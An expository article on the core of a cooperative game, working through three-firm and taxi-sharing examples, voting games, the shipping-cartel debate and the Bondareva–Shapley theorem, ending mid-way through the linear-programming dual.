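# The core of a cooperative game and when a core allocation exists

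## Cooperative games and the core

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together and how they might divide the proceeds. The core, one of its central concepts, is the set of ways to divide the whole group's earnings so that no smaller group receives less than it could earn by itself. Economists and game theorists use the core to ask whether a joint venture, a cost-sharing agreement or a market can remain stable when any subset of the participants is free to leave and deal separately. Depending on the situation, the core may contain a great many divisions or none.

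Neighbouring towns spend less if they build one water plant together than if they build several, and firms earn more if they pool their delivery networks. They then have to divide the gain, and any subgroup that finds its share too small can threaten to set up on its own. Non-cooperative game theory would model this by listing every move open to each player, in order. Cooperative game theory leaves out those details and takes as given what each group can secure for its members. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) frames the theory's question as what payoff each player will then receive.

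### Players, coalitions and values

A cooperative game has a finite set N of n players, who may be people, firms, towns or states. Any nonempty subset S of N is a coalition, including a single player and the full set N, which is called the grand coalition. Each coalition has a value v(S), the total payoff it can secure by itself. The empty set has value 0.

Payoff here means money or something that behaves like it, so moving one unit from one player to another lowers the first player's payoff by one and raises the second's by one. Game theorists call this assumption transferable utility. Because members can divide payoff freely, a single number, the coalition's value, is enough to describe what a coalition can achieve. A transferable-utility game, or game for short, consists of a set of players and a value for every coalition.

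Shubik (1992) recalls in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* that most economists of the 1950s thought the assumption made cooperative game theory nearly useless to them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* founded the field, had adopted it because it made games of many players far easier to represent and to calculate with. Serrano points out that using v(S) also means assuming that players outside S cannot stop S from obtaining that amount, as they might in a price war.

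An allocation is a list x = (x1, ..., xn) of payoffs, one per player, that adds up to v(N). The symbol x(S) stands for the total payoff to the members of S. An allocation is individually rational if each player i gets at least what i could earn alone, so that xi ≥ v(i). Much of the literature calls an individually rational allocation an "imputation".

Why should the players be dividing v(N) at all, when they could split into separate groups? The usual reason is superadditivity. A game is superadditive if two disjoint coalitions can always earn at least as much together as apart:

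v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common.

Superadditivity is plausible when a merged group can let its two parts act as they did separately, but it can fail when large groups are costly to coordinate. As *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) observes, no partition of the players in a superadditive game earns more in total than v(N), so v(N) is at least the sum of what the players earn singly, and individually rational allocations exist. Superadditivity does not guarantee that an allocation can also satisfy every larger coalition at the same time.

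### One equation and a list of inequalities

The core of a game is the set of allocations x that satisfy

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Any member of this set is a core allocation.

The equation requires the payoffs to add up to exactly v(N). The players have no more than v(N) to divide, and if they divided less, they could share the remainder and all be better off.

The inequalities ensure that no coalition can make all its members better off by leaving. If a coalition S receives less than its value, so that x(S) < v(S), its members could withdraw, earn v(S), pay each member what x had offered, and split the remaining v(S) − x(S) equally, leaving each of them strictly better off. If instead x(S) ≥ v(S), the members cannot all gain by leaving, because their new payoffs would have to add up to more than x(S), and therefore to more than v(S), which is all the coalition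 has. A coalition that receives exactly its value is indifferent between staying and leaving, and the definition allows this.

For a coalition of one player, the inequality is just individual rationality, so the core applies to groups a requirement that most people would accept for individuals. With three players there are six inequalities besides the equation, and with twenty there are more than a million. Because they are all linear, if two allocations each give S at least v(S), then so does their average. The core therefore has no holes or dents, and the lecture notes *The Core* use this fact to draw it for games with two and three players.

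In many applications the players share a cost, and the inequalities for coalitions are reversed. Let k(S) be the lowest cost at which coalition S can serve itself, and let x list what each player pays. The payments must cover the total cost, x(N) = k(N), and no coalition should pay more than the cost of serving itself, x(S) ≤ k(S). *The Core* gives the example of houses that need to be connected to a power plant, either directly or through another house. Suppose a line from the plant costs 10 to the first house and 8 to the second, and a line between the houses costs 5. The cheapest way to connect both houses costs 8 + 5 = 13. The first house will pay at most 10 and the second at most 8, so the first pays between 5 and 10 and the second pays the rest.

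The same example can be written as a game about earnings by treating savings as profit. The two houses would spend a total of 18 separately, and they save 5 by working together. Each house saves nothing alone, so the core consists of every split of the 5 in which neither house loses. This conversion is always possible, so results about one kind of game carry over to the other.

### Three firms with 100 to divide

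Three firms are considering a joint project. None of them earns anything alone. Firms 1 and 2 together can earn 60, firms 1 and 3 can earn 50, and firms 2 and 3 can earn 40. All three together earn a total c. With v(12) as shorthand for the value of the coalition of firms 1 and 2, the values are:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = 60, v(13) = 50, v(23) = 40, v(N) = c.

The total c must be at least 60 for the game to be superadditive, since firms 1 and 2 earn 60 without firm 3. With c = 100, the conditions for a core allocation are as follows.

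| Coalition | Condition | The same condition as a limit on the firm left out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | x1 ≥ 0 | |
| Firm 2 | x2 ≥ 0 | |
| Firm 3 | x3 ≥ 0 | |
| Firms 1 and 2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 60 | x3 ≤ 40 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | x1 + x3 ≥ 50 | x2 ≤ 50 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | x2 + x3 ≥ 40 | x1 ≤ 60 |
| All three | x1 + x2 + x3 = 100 | |

The last column follows by subtraction. The three payoffs add up to 100, so if firms 1 and 2 must have at least 60, at most 40 remains for firm 3. Dehez and Pacini apply this step to three-player games in general, where a player can receive no more than v(N) minus the value the other two can obtain together. This ceiling is the amount the player adds by joining last. Firm 3 raises the total from 60 to 100, and if it asked for more than 40, the other two would do better without it.

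So firm 1 gets at most 60, firm 2 at most 50 and firm 3 at most 40. The allocation (45, 35, 20) is within these limits and is in the core. Firms 1 and 2 together receive 80, firms 1 and 3 receive 65, and firms 2 and 3 receive 55, which is more than the 60, 50 and 40 these pairs could earn on their own. The allocation (20, 35, 45) is outside the core because firm 3 gets 5 more than its limit, leaving firms 1 and 2 with 55 when they could earn 60 on their own.

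Together, the ceilings also imply a minimum payoff for firm 1 that no single line of the table shows. Firms 2 and 3 can take at most 50 + 40 = 90 between them, so firm 1 gets at least 10 in every core allocation, although it earns nothing alone. This minimum reflects firm 1's membership in the two most valuable pairs. Firms 2 and 3 have no such guarantee, since each gets nothing in at least one core allocation.

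With three players one can draw all this on paper. Take a triangle with equal sides and let each corner stand for giving the entire 100 to one firm. Every point of the triangle is then one individually rational allocation, and a point nearer to a firm's corner gives that firm more. Each ceiling slices off a corner along a line parallel to the opposite side. The ceiling of 60 for firm 1 removes 16 percent of the triangle's area, the ceiling of 50 for firm 2 removes 25 percent, and the ceiling of 40 for firm 3 removes 36 percent. The last two slices overlap in a sliver of 1 percent. What remains, 24 percent of the triangle, is the core. It has four sides, and its corners are

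(60, 40, 0), (50, 50, 0), (10, 50, 40) and (60, 0, 40).

A smaller total c would give a smaller core.

Setting the firms' separate earnings to zero loses no generality. Suppose firm 1 also owned a warehouse that brought in 10 whatever else the firm did. Every coalition containing firm 1 would be worth 10 more, every core allocation would pay firm 1 exactly 10 more, and the polygon would keep its size and shape. Changing the currency loses no generality either. Dehez and Pacini use both facts to rescale three-player games so that single players earn 0 and the grand coalition earns 1. On that scale, the three pairs here are worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

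### Domination

An older way to describe the core compares allocations with one another. Firms 1 and 2 can respond to the earlier allocation (20, 35, 45) by proposing (22.5, 37.5, 40). Both firms gain, and together they can earn the 60 they need without firm 3, so the new allocation is said to dominate the old one.

An allocation y dominates x if there is a coalition S such that every member of S gets more under y than under x, and y(S) ≤ v(S). The second condition means that S can provide its members' payoffs under y from its own value. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, explains this condition by saying that the coalition's preference must be "not idle", meaning that the coalition must be able to act on it.

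Domination is a relation between two ways of dividing v(N). Here it means that firms 1 and 2 have the means to reject one division in favour of the other, and it does not predict what would happen after a break-up. The counterproposal can therefore assign 40 to firm 3, even though firm 3 would earn nothing if the other two really left.

Is the core then the same thing as the set of undominated allocations? One half of the answer is immediate. If y dominates x through S, then x(S) < y(S) ≤ v(S), so x fails the inequality for S. No core allocation is ever dominated. For the other half, take an individually rational allocation x outside the core, with x(S) < v(S) for some S. To build an allocation that dominates it, give the members of S their old payoffs plus equal shares of the shortfall v(S) − x(S). This uses up v(S). The remaining v(N) − v(S) has to go to the players outside S, and it must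 be enough to give each of them at least what they earn alone. The construction works whenever

v(S) + (the sum of v(i) over all players i outside S) ≤ v(N) for every coalition S.

Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, state this condition and call it very weak. Superadditivity implies it, and so does the existence of a core allocation, because such an allocation pays S at least v(S) and each player i outside S at least v(i), all out of v(N). Hence, if the core is not empty, it is exactly the set of undominated, individually rational allocations.

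The core and the set of undominated allocations can differ only in games that are not superadditive. Suppose firms 1 and 2 earn 60 together, all three firms earn only 50, and every other coalition earns 0. The allocation (25, 25, 0) is not in the core, because firms 1 and 2 receive 50 together and could earn 60 on their own. But no allocation dominates it, because a dominating allocation would have to give both firms more than 25 out of a total of 50, which would leave firm 3 with less than zero. Domination only involves comparing divisions of the 50, so it does not capture the pair's incentive to leave. Kikuta, in *A property of the undominated core for TU games*, calls the set of undominated allocations the undominated core. *On the cores of cooperative games* (1997) calls it the D-core and gives conditions under which it equals the core.

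Stability is a related but more demanding property. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2021) call a core stable if its members between them dominate every individually rational allocation outside it. In the three-firm game, every allocation outside the core is dominated by some other allocation, but not always by one in the core. At (5, 50, 45), for example, firms 1 and 2 together receive 55 and can object. Any allocation they propose instead must pay firm 2 more than 50, which no core allocation does, so some coalition would reject their proposal too. The core at c = 100 is therefore not stable, but the exceptions all lie in the 1 percent of individually rational allocations where firm 2 has at least 50 and firm 3 at least 40.

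### Where the idea came from

The idea predates game theory and goes back at least to *Mathematical Psychics*, in which Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1881) studied traders who are free to "recontract", or drop one agreement for a better one without asking the partners they leave behind. An auctioneer does this whenever a higher bid comes in. Edgeworth called a contract a settlement if the parties to it could not all agree to change it, and a final settlement if recontracting among the competitors also could not upset it. The first condition corresponds roughly to the core's equation and the second to its inequalities. Edgeworth's traders exchanged goods and had no freely transferable payoff, so the setting was more general than that of the three firms.

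Game theorists reached the same set through their work on stable sets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed stable sets, as they were later called, as the solution of a game. A stable set is a set of allocations in which none dominates another and every allocation outside the set is dominated by one inside it. An allocation that nothing dominates must therefore belong to every stable set. Donald Gillies, a mathematics student at Princeton, studied stable sets and their intersection in his 1953 thesis and published a fuller treatment in 1959. Shubik, then a graduate student there, believes that Lloyd Shapley named the core. Shubik's contribution to their conversations was to notice that Edgeworth already had the idea. The group took some years to understand the connection fully. With one trader on each side of a market, the core and the stable set are identical, and they saw the difference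 clearly only when they looked at two traders on each side. As late as 1963 Shapley and Shubik, in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, offered "Edgeworth solution" as another name for the core.

Scholars still disagree over who first defined the core. Aumann wrote in 1961 that Gillies was the first to define it explicitly. Three years later he added that Shapley had developed it as an independent solution in lectures at Princeton in the autumn of 1953, a remark quoted in Gordon's *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"* (2000). Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, goes further and argues that the core was first defined as a solution in Shapley's 1955 paper on markets as cooperative games, not in Gillies's work. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as defining a solution. Dehez and Pacini sensibly credit Gillies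 with introducing the set as part of the theory of stable sets, and Shapley with establishing it as a solution in its own right.

### What a core allocation does not settle

The core usually does not determine a unique division. In the three-firm game at c = 100, it rules out about three quarters of the individually rational allocations but does not select among the rest, in which firm 1's payoff can be anything from 10 to 60. Edgeworth had already described this problem, calling contract "indeterminate" when there were indefinitely many final settlements. The problem was worst for two parties bargaining in isolation, and Edgeworth expected competition to narrow the range of settlements.

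An allocation in the core is not necessarily fair. In a two-player example from *The Core*, each player can earn 5 alone and the two can earn 20 together. The players are identical in the game, yet the core contains every split from (5, 15) to (15, 5), and only (10, 10) treats them equally. In the three-firm example, the core at c = 100 contains both the equal split and (60, 0, 40), which gives firm 2 nothing. An equal split can also lie outside the core. If firms 1 and 2 could earn 70 together, they would reject an equal split of 100 among the three firms because it would give them less than 67 between them.

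Serrano presents the core as a prediction. Where coalitions can form freely, we should not expect to see an allocation that some coalition can improve on. Serrano uses the Shapley value to recommend who deserves what. It gives each player an average of what that player adds to the various coalitions. The Shapley value can fall outside the core, because a division that rewards contributions may leave some coalition with less than it could earn on its own.

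The core is also incomplete as a prediction because its definition doesn't describe the bargaining that would lead players to a core allocation. Motty Perry and Philip Reny modelled this bargaining in 1994. In their model, which Serrano summarises, negotiation runs in continuous time and anyone may speak first. The speaker proposes a coalition that includes the speaker and a way to divide its value. If all the members accept, they leave with their payoffs and the others continue negotiating; if anyone refuses, any player may make a new proposal. It matters that the order isn't fixed, because a procedure that always let the same player open would tend to favour that player and could not produce the whole core. Perry and Reny proved that if the game and every smaller game among some of its players have core allocations, the outcomes of one class of self-enforcing strategies in this procedure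 are exactly the core.

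## Why the core can be empty

Perry and Reny's result applies only to games that have core allocations, and some simple games have none. Suppose three players divide 1 unit of money by majority vote. Any two of them can take the whole unit and leave the third with nothing. A player alone therefore earns 0, each pair earns 1, and all three together also earn 1.

A core allocation would have to satisfy

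x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 + x3 ≥ 1 and x2 + x3 ≥ 1.

Each player appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them gives 2x(N) ≥ 3. The payoffs would have to total at least 1.5, but the players have only 1 to divide, so the core is empty.

Two players can improve on any proposed split. At least one player receives a positive amount, so the other two receive less than 1 between them. They can take the whole unit and share the difference. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree on (0.5, 0.5, 0). Player 3 offers 0.6 to player 1 and keeps 0.4, which gives (0.6, 0, 0.4). Player 2 now has nothing and offers 0.6 to player 3, which gives (0, 0.4, 0.6). Player 1 then offers player 2 an equal split, which returns them to (0.5, 0.5, 0), even though both members of the new pair gained at every step.

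### The three firms with less to divide

Adding the constraints for the three firms in the same way, with pairs that can earn 60, 50 and 40, shows that a core allocation must satisfy 2x(N) ≥ 150. A core allocation can therefore exist only if the total c is at least 75.

At c = 75, the total is just enough to give each pair what it could earn on its own, so each pair must receive exactly that amount. Firms 1 and 2 together get 60, which leaves 15 for firm 3. In the same way, firm 2 gets 75 − 50 = 25 and firm 1 gets 75 − 40 = 35. The core, which was four-sided at c = 100, is now the single point (35, 25, 15). *The Core* has a similar example, in which the pairs earn 90, 80 and 70 and all three players together earn 120. The only core allocation is (50, 40, 30), and any reduction in the total empties the core.

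Now let c = 72. Firm 1 can receive at most 32 before the other two do better without it, firm 2 at most 22 and firm 3 at most 12. These limits add up to 66, so the firms cannot hand out the remaining 6 without giving some pair a reason to leave. The counter-offers can again go round in a circle:

| Allocation | Who can improve on it | Their counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| (35, 25, 12) | Firms 1 and 3, who have 47 and can earn 50 | (36, 22, 14) |
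| (36, 22, 14) | Firms 2 and 3, who have 36 and can earn 40 | (32, 24, 16) |
| (32, 24, 16) | Firms 1 and 2, who have 56 and can earn 60 | (35, 25, 12) |

The game is still superadditive at c = 72. Breaking up would reduce the firms' combined total by at least 12, but however they divide the 72, some pair of firms could earn more together without the third.

For three players, the sum of the pair values settles the matter. Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Cores of 3-distant convex games*, state that a superadditive three-player game has a nonempty core if and only if

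v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2v(N).

Adding the pair inequalities shows that the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because each player's payoff has a floor, which is what the player earns alone, and a ceiling, which is v(N) minus what the other two can earn. Superadditivity ensures that no floor is above its ceiling and that the floors add up to at most v(N). The ceilings add up to 3v(N) minus the sum of the pair values, which is at least v(N) exactly when the condition holds. If it holds, the players can raise the payoffs from their floors, without passing any ceiling, until they have distributed v(N).

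### Sharing taxis

Sjostrom (2009), in *Competition and Cooperation in Liner Shipping*, works through a small market with the same difficulty, devised by the economist George Bittlingmayer. A taxi to the airport costs £5 and holds at most two passengers, each of whom would pay up to £10. One passenger travelling alone gains £5, and two sharing a taxi gain £15 between them. Three passengers need two taxis and gain 30 − 10 = £20. In a core allocation, each pair must receive at least £15, so the three passengers together must receive at least 45/2 = £22.50. This is more than the £20 available, so the core is empty.

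Suppose A and B share a taxi and pay £2.50 each, while C travels alone and pays £5. C can invite A to share C's taxi for £1. A then saves £1.50 and C saves £1, but B has to pay £5 and so has the same reason to make an offer that C had. Every such arrangement uses two taxis and produces the full £20, so the passengers always travel efficiently, but no way of dividing the cost is stable.

### Voting games and veto players

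In a simple game, every coalition either wins and earns 1 or loses and earns 0, and the grand coalition wins. Such games can represent votes, with the 1 standing for whatever the winners have to share. A simple game has a nonempty core if and only if it has a veto player, meaning a player who belongs to every winning coalition.

To prove one direction, we assume there is a veto player and give that player the entire 1. Every winning coalition includes the veto player and so receives 1, and every losing coalition receives at least 0, so no coalition can do better on its own.

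For the other direction, suppose x is a core allocation. Each player receives at least 0, since anyone can get that much alone. Every winning coalition receives at least 1, which is the total available, so the players outside it receive 0. If there were no veto player, each player would be outside some winning coalition and would receive 0. The payoffs would then add up to 0 instead of 1, so there must be a veto player.

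By the same argument, the core consists of all allocations that give nothing to players without a veto and divide the 1 among the veto players, with none of them receiving a negative amount.

Suppose three shareholders have 50, 30 and 20 votes and need more than 50 votes to win. The largest shareholder cannot win alone, but the other two have only 50 votes between them, so the largest has a veto. The only core allocation is (1, 0, 0). If the largest shareholder sells one vote to the second, the holdings become 49, 31 and 20. Any two shareholders can now win, so nobody has a veto and the core is empty.

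A stricter voting rule can create more vetoes. If the holdings stay as they were originally but winning requires more than 75 votes, every winning coalition must include both the first and the second shareholder, and the core contains every split between them. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025) call this kind of game a unanimity game in *On the set of balanced games*. In a unanimity game, a coalition wins exactly when it contains every member of some fixed group, and the core is always nonempty.

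### Games in which only size matters

In a symmetric game, a coalition's value depends only on how many members it has. The core is nonempty if and only if no coalition earns more per head than the grand coalition does. If v(S) is the value of a coalition with s members, the condition is

v(S)/s ≤ v(N)/n for every coalition S.

If the condition holds, an equal split is in the core, because it pays a coalition S of s players s × v(N)/n, which is at least v(S). If the condition fails, some coalition size s yields more than v(N)/n per player. Under any allocation, the s lowest-paid players receive on average no more than v(N)/n each. They could earn more by leaving together, so no allocation is in the core. A symmetric game therefore has a core allocation only if the equal split is one.

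In the majority game, a pair earns 1/2 per head and the grand coalition only 1/3. The taxi game is also symmetric, and the criterion shows how its core depends on the number of passengers:

| Passengers | Taxis | Total gain | Gain per head | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | £15 | £7.50 | Nonempty |
| 3 | 2 | £20 | £6.67 | Empty |
| 4 | 2 | £30 | £7.50 | Nonempty |
| 5 | 3 | £35 | £7.00 | Empty |

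A full taxi yields £7.50 per passenger. An even number of passengers can all travel in full taxis, but an odd number leaves one taxi with an empty seat. Any two passengers can avoid contributing to the cost of that seat by sharing a full taxi.

### Too little to divide, or too many claims on it

The core is empty if the players could split into separate groups that together earn more than v(N). A core allocation must give each group at least its own value, and v(N) is too small to cover all of these values. This happens in the three-firm game when c is below 60. In a superadditive game, no such split can earn more than v(N).

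When c is between 60 and 75, the grand coalition earns at least as much as any set of separate groups, but the core is empty because the pairs overlap. Firm 1 can threaten to leave with firm 2 or with firm 3. It could carry out only one of these threats at a time, but a core allocation must give neither pair a reason to leave. An interpretation in *The Core* helps explain the figure of 75. If each pair worked together half of the time, every firm would be fully occupied, and the three pairs would earn (60 + 50 + 40)/2 = 75 in total. The core is empty when this total is more than c. The general theorem on balanced games extends the comparison to any number of players and includes ordinary partitions as the case in which every group works full time.

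If the core is empty only because the grand coalition is wasteful, the players can solve the problem by splitting up. In the earlier example where firms 1 and 2 earn 60 together but all three earn only 50, the pair can leave and take 30 each, and no coalition can then do better. Splitting up does not always work. In the three-firm game with c = 55, separating firm 3 from the other two raises total earnings to 60, but satisfying the overlapping pairs still requires 75.

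### What an empty core predicts

When the core is empty, some coalition can make all its members better off by leaving, whatever the allocation. Whether it leaves depends on factors outside the definition of the core, including how long negotiations take and whether the members expect their new agreement to last. An empty core therefore doesn't imply that bargaining will never end or that cooperation will break down. In the majority game, for example, player 1 gains by giving up 0.5 to accept 0.6 from player 3, then loses everything when player 3 accepts player 2's offer. A player who foresees this might decline the 0.6 and keep the 0.5.

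Other solution concepts can select allocations even when the core is empty. In the majority game, the three allocations (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) form a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set. None dominates another, because moving from one to another benefits only one player, who cannot win alone. In any other allocation, at least two players have less than 0.5, and they can both gain by taking half each. Under this solution, two players team up and share equally, but the theory does not determine which two.

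Laboratory evidence suggests that the core affects which coalition forms. *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of three people bargained freely over whom to work with and how to divide the payoff. A nonempty core strongly encouraged all three to cooperate. This is a good reason to treat an empty core as a sign that the grand coalition may not form. It is weaker evidence that bargaining will go on endlessly, because two players can still reach an agreement that excludes the third.

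Sjostrom points out that the three taxi passengers might split the fare equally because they are friends, or because it is the custom and they would be ashamed to break it. Such considerations discourage passengers from leaving the group, but the values in the game are set as if nothing did. I would therefore read an empty core as a conditional prediction that no division of v(N) will last if coalitions can form and dissolve freely.

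### Industries with avoidable fixed costs

One dispute over empty cores concerns industries such as shipping. The University of Chicago economist Lester Telser argued that competition in these industries may have no stable outcome. In *The Usefulness of Core Theory in Economics* (1994), he defends the core, which has a reputation for being too abstract, as a practical tool for studying how industries are organised.

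The argument depends on avoidable fixed costs, which a firm pays in full if it operates at all and avoids if it does not. For example, fuel and crew for a voyage cost much the same whether the ship is full or half empty. A firm with such costs will not operate unless the price covers its lowest possible average cost, and at that price it wants to supply a whole shipload. Suppose customers want two and a half shiploads. With two ships, prices are high enough to attract a third, but with three, all of them lose money until one leaves, and the process can begin again. A shipping line cannot store unused capacity to smooth out the mismatch, as a manufacturer could by storing goods.

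Telser's followers concluded that some agreements between competitors might be efficient. Bittlingmayer (1989), in *The Economic Problem of Fixed Costs and What Legal Research Can Contribute*, argues that banning cartels in such industries can have costs as well as benefits. The legal scholar John Wiley had objected to this line of work in 1987, under the heading "A Good Idea for Policymakers to Ignore", because nobody had shown empty cores to be costly. The taxi game partly supports his objection. With any odd number of passengers from three upwards, the total gain is £2.50 less than a core allocation would require. That is a substantial sum for three passengers, but if there were 101, two who abandoned an equal split to share a taxi would gain only about 5p between them, and a little inconvenience would stop them.

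Experiments show that the problem can be serious in small markets. Van Boening and Wilcox (1996), in *Avoidable Cost*, studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. These auctions had been very efficient under many other cost conditions, but large avoidable costs made them less efficient and less stable. Sjostrom also cites a later experiment in which sellers with high avoidable costs formed cartels that produced more efficient results than competition did.

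Evidence from real shipping markets is harder to interpret. From the 1870s, shipping lines formed "conferences", agreements that set prices on a route and sometimes limited the number of sailings. In 1989, Sjostrom found that output rose with a conference's market share, whereas an ordinary cartel restricts output to raise prices. He also found that conferences were more dominant where demand varied more. Both findings fit the empty-core explanation. In 1992, Stephen Craig Pirrong found evidence that shipping costs had the shape the theory requires.

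Sagers (2006), in *The Demise of Regulation in Ocean Shipping*, finds this evidence weak because Sjostrom used a highly simplified model and Pirrong estimated the costs of a single operator. Sagers also questions the theory's assumptions, arguing that a shipping line has good reason to stay away if it expects its arrival to push prices below cost, and that lines need not add capacity one whole ship at a time. After the United States partly deregulated the industry in 1999, shipping lines made more use of agreements to share ships and cargo space. Sagers concludes that shipping markets do not have empty cores. However, the sharing agreements are a form of cooperation between competitors, so they are stronger evidence against the need for price-fixing than against Telser's view that competition alone may not produce a stable outcome.

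The European Union ended its antitrust exemption for shipping conferences in 2008. EUbusiness' *Brussels ends antitrust block exemption for liner shipping* (2023) reports the European Commission's decision to let a separate exemption for shipping consortia expire in April 2024, on the grounds that it no longer promoted competition. Shipping Australia (2023), an industry body, quotes Professor Haralambides, who blames the ban on conferences for leaving the industry with fewer and stronger alliances. Bittlingmayer's theory also implies that firms barred from making agreements will tend to merge. But the savings from larger ships would encourage concentration too, even in a market with a nonempty core.

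## The balancedness condition for a nonempty core

For three players, adding the core inequalities for the pairs, in which every player appears twice, gave a minimum for v(N). With more players, there are many more ways to combine coalitions so that everyone appears equally often, and each gives its own minimum. According to the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a game has a core allocation exactly when v(N) meets all of these minimums.

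Olga Bondareva, a mathematician at Leningrad State University, published the theorem in 1963 in a Russian paper on linear programming and cooperative games, which went largely unnoticed in the West. Shapley (1967) independently reached the same result in *On balanced sets and cores* and introduced the word "balanced". *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) credits Bondareva with proving the theorem "in effect".

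### Balanced collections

A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition S in it can be assigned a positive weight λ(S) so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1.

The weights can be read as shares of time. If each player has one unit of time, λ(S) is the share that every member of S gives to S, and the condition requires each player's shares to add up to the whole unit. Shapley and Shubik call λ(S) the fraction of "himself" that a member devotes to the coalition's activity. The coalition then earns λ(S)v(S), so a pair worth 60 earns 30 if its members give it half their time.

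The collection {12, 13, 23} is balanced with weights of 1/2, because each player belongs to two of the three pairs. Weights can also differ within a collection. With four players, {12, 13, 14, 234} is balanced as follows:

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/3 | 1/3 | | |
| 13 | 1/3 | | 1/3 | |
| 14 | 1/3 | | | 1/3 |
| 234 | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
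| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By contrast, the collection {12, 13} is not balanced for three players. Players 2 and 3 each belong to only one of the pairs, so both pairs would need a weight of 1, and player 1 would have to supply two units of time.

When all the weights equal 1, the groups partition the players, so each player belongs to exactly one group and spends the whole unit there.

Each player's shares must add up to one, but the shares need not fit into a timetable. For example, the three pairs cannot each operate for half of the same day, because firm 3 has no partner while firms 1 and 2 work together. A timetable would divide the players into separate groups at every moment, so superadditivity already ensures that no combination of coalitions they could schedule is worth more than the grand coalition. Balancedness extends this limit to overlapping combinations that they could not schedule.

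Shapley also gives a geometric test. For three players, each corner of a triangle represents a player, and the midpoint of each side represents the pair at its ends. A collection is balanced if the centre of the triangle is a weighted average of the points for its coalitions, with every weight positive. The midpoints of the three sides surround the centre, so {12, 13, 23} is balanced. The line between the midpoints for 12 and 13 passes between the centre and the corner for player 1, who is in both pairs, so {12, 13} is not balanced. With more players, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional figure, and the point for a coalition is the centre of gravity of its members' corners.

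### The theorem and its easier half

A game is balanced if, for every balanced collection and all weights that balance it,

the sum of λ(S)v(S) over the coalitions in the collection ≤ v(N).

In terms of time, no way of spreading the players' time over coalitions earns more than the grand coalition earns with everybody in it full time. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem can now be stated in one line:

A game has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced.

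One direction only requires adding up inequalities. Take a four-player game in which player 1 earns 60 with any one or two of the others, players 2, 3 and 4 earn 90 together, and all four earn 110. Every other coalition earns 0. The game is superadditive, since no division into separate groups earns more than 90. A core allocation would have to satisfy

x1 + x2 ≥ 60, x1 + x3 ≥ 60, x1 + x4 ≥ 60 and x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 90.

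Adding 1/3 of each of the first three inequalities to 2/3 of the last gives x(N) on the left, because each player's payoff has a total coefficient of 1, and 20 + 20 + 20 + 60 = 120 on the right. The four players have only 110, so the core is empty.

The same steps work for any game. If x is a core allocation, then for any balanced collection

sum of λ(S)v(S) ≤ sum of λ(S)x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The inequality holds because x(S) ≥ v(S) and the weights are positive. The first equality holds because player i's payoff appears in the second sum once for every coalition containing i, and the weights of those coalitions add up to 1. A game with a core allocation is therefore balanced.

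### Linear programs and their duals

The proof of the other direction must show that every balanced game has a core allocation, without having a candidate allocation to start from. The usual proof uses linear programming. A linear program is the problem of minimizing or maximizing a linear expression, such as a total payment, subject to linear equations and inequalities.

For the three firms, set the total c aside for a moment and consider the smallest sum of money that would satisfy every firm and every pair:

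minimise x1 + x2 + x3
subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 60, x1 + x3 ≥ 50, x2 + x3 ≥ 40, and x1, x2, x3 ≥ 0.

The payoffs (50, 10, 30) satisfy all the constraints and add up to 90, so the minimum total is at most 90. Adding the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 60 and x3 ≥ 0 shows that the total is at least 60. The minimum therefore lies between 60 and 90.

Both limits can be improved to 75. The payoffs (35, 25, 15), the only core allocation at c = 75, add up to 75, and adding half of each pair constraint gives x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 75. The minimum is therefore exactly 75, and there is no need to check other payoffs or combinations of constraints.

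Finding the largest lower limit is also a linear program, whose variables are the multipliers on the constraints. This program is called the dual, and the original is called the primal. No such limit can exceed the total of any payoffs that satisfy the constraints, a fact known as weak duality. Strong duality is the deeper result that if the primal has an optimal solution, then so does the dual, and their optimal values are equal.

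A mechanical picture makes strong duality plausible. A ball sits in the region of payoffs that satisfy all the constraints, where each constraint is a flat wall. A steady force pulls the ball towards lower totals and acts equally on all three payoffs. The ball comes to rest at (35, 25, 15), in the corner where the walls for the three pairs meet. Each wall pushes at right angles to its surface, so the wall for firms 1 and 2 pushes their two payoffs up equally and has no effect on firm 3's. Since the ball is at rest, the walls' pushes cancel the force, and each wall pushes on each of its two payoffs half as hard as the force does.

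Those pushes are balancing weights, because the pushes from the coalitions containing any given firm add up to 1. Only a wall that touches the ball can push it, so every coalition with a positive weight receives exactly its value. The weighted sum of the coalitions' values therefore equals the weighted sum of their payoffs, which is x(N), so the two programs have the same optimal value.

### From duality to a core allocation

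For a general game with at least two players, the primal is

minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than N.

This program has an optimal solution, since large enough payoffs satisfy every constraint and the total is always at least the sum of what the players can earn alone. Let m be the minimum total. The core is nonempty exactly when m ≤ v(N). A core allocation satisfies all the constraints and its payoffs add up to v(N), so if one exists, m ≤ v(N). Conversely, if m ≤ v(N), take payoffs that achieve the minimum and give the remaining v(N) − m to any player. Every coalition still has at least its value, and the payoffs now add up to v(N), so they form a core allocation.

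The dual has one variable λ(S) for each coalition other than N:

maximise the sum of λ(S)v(S)
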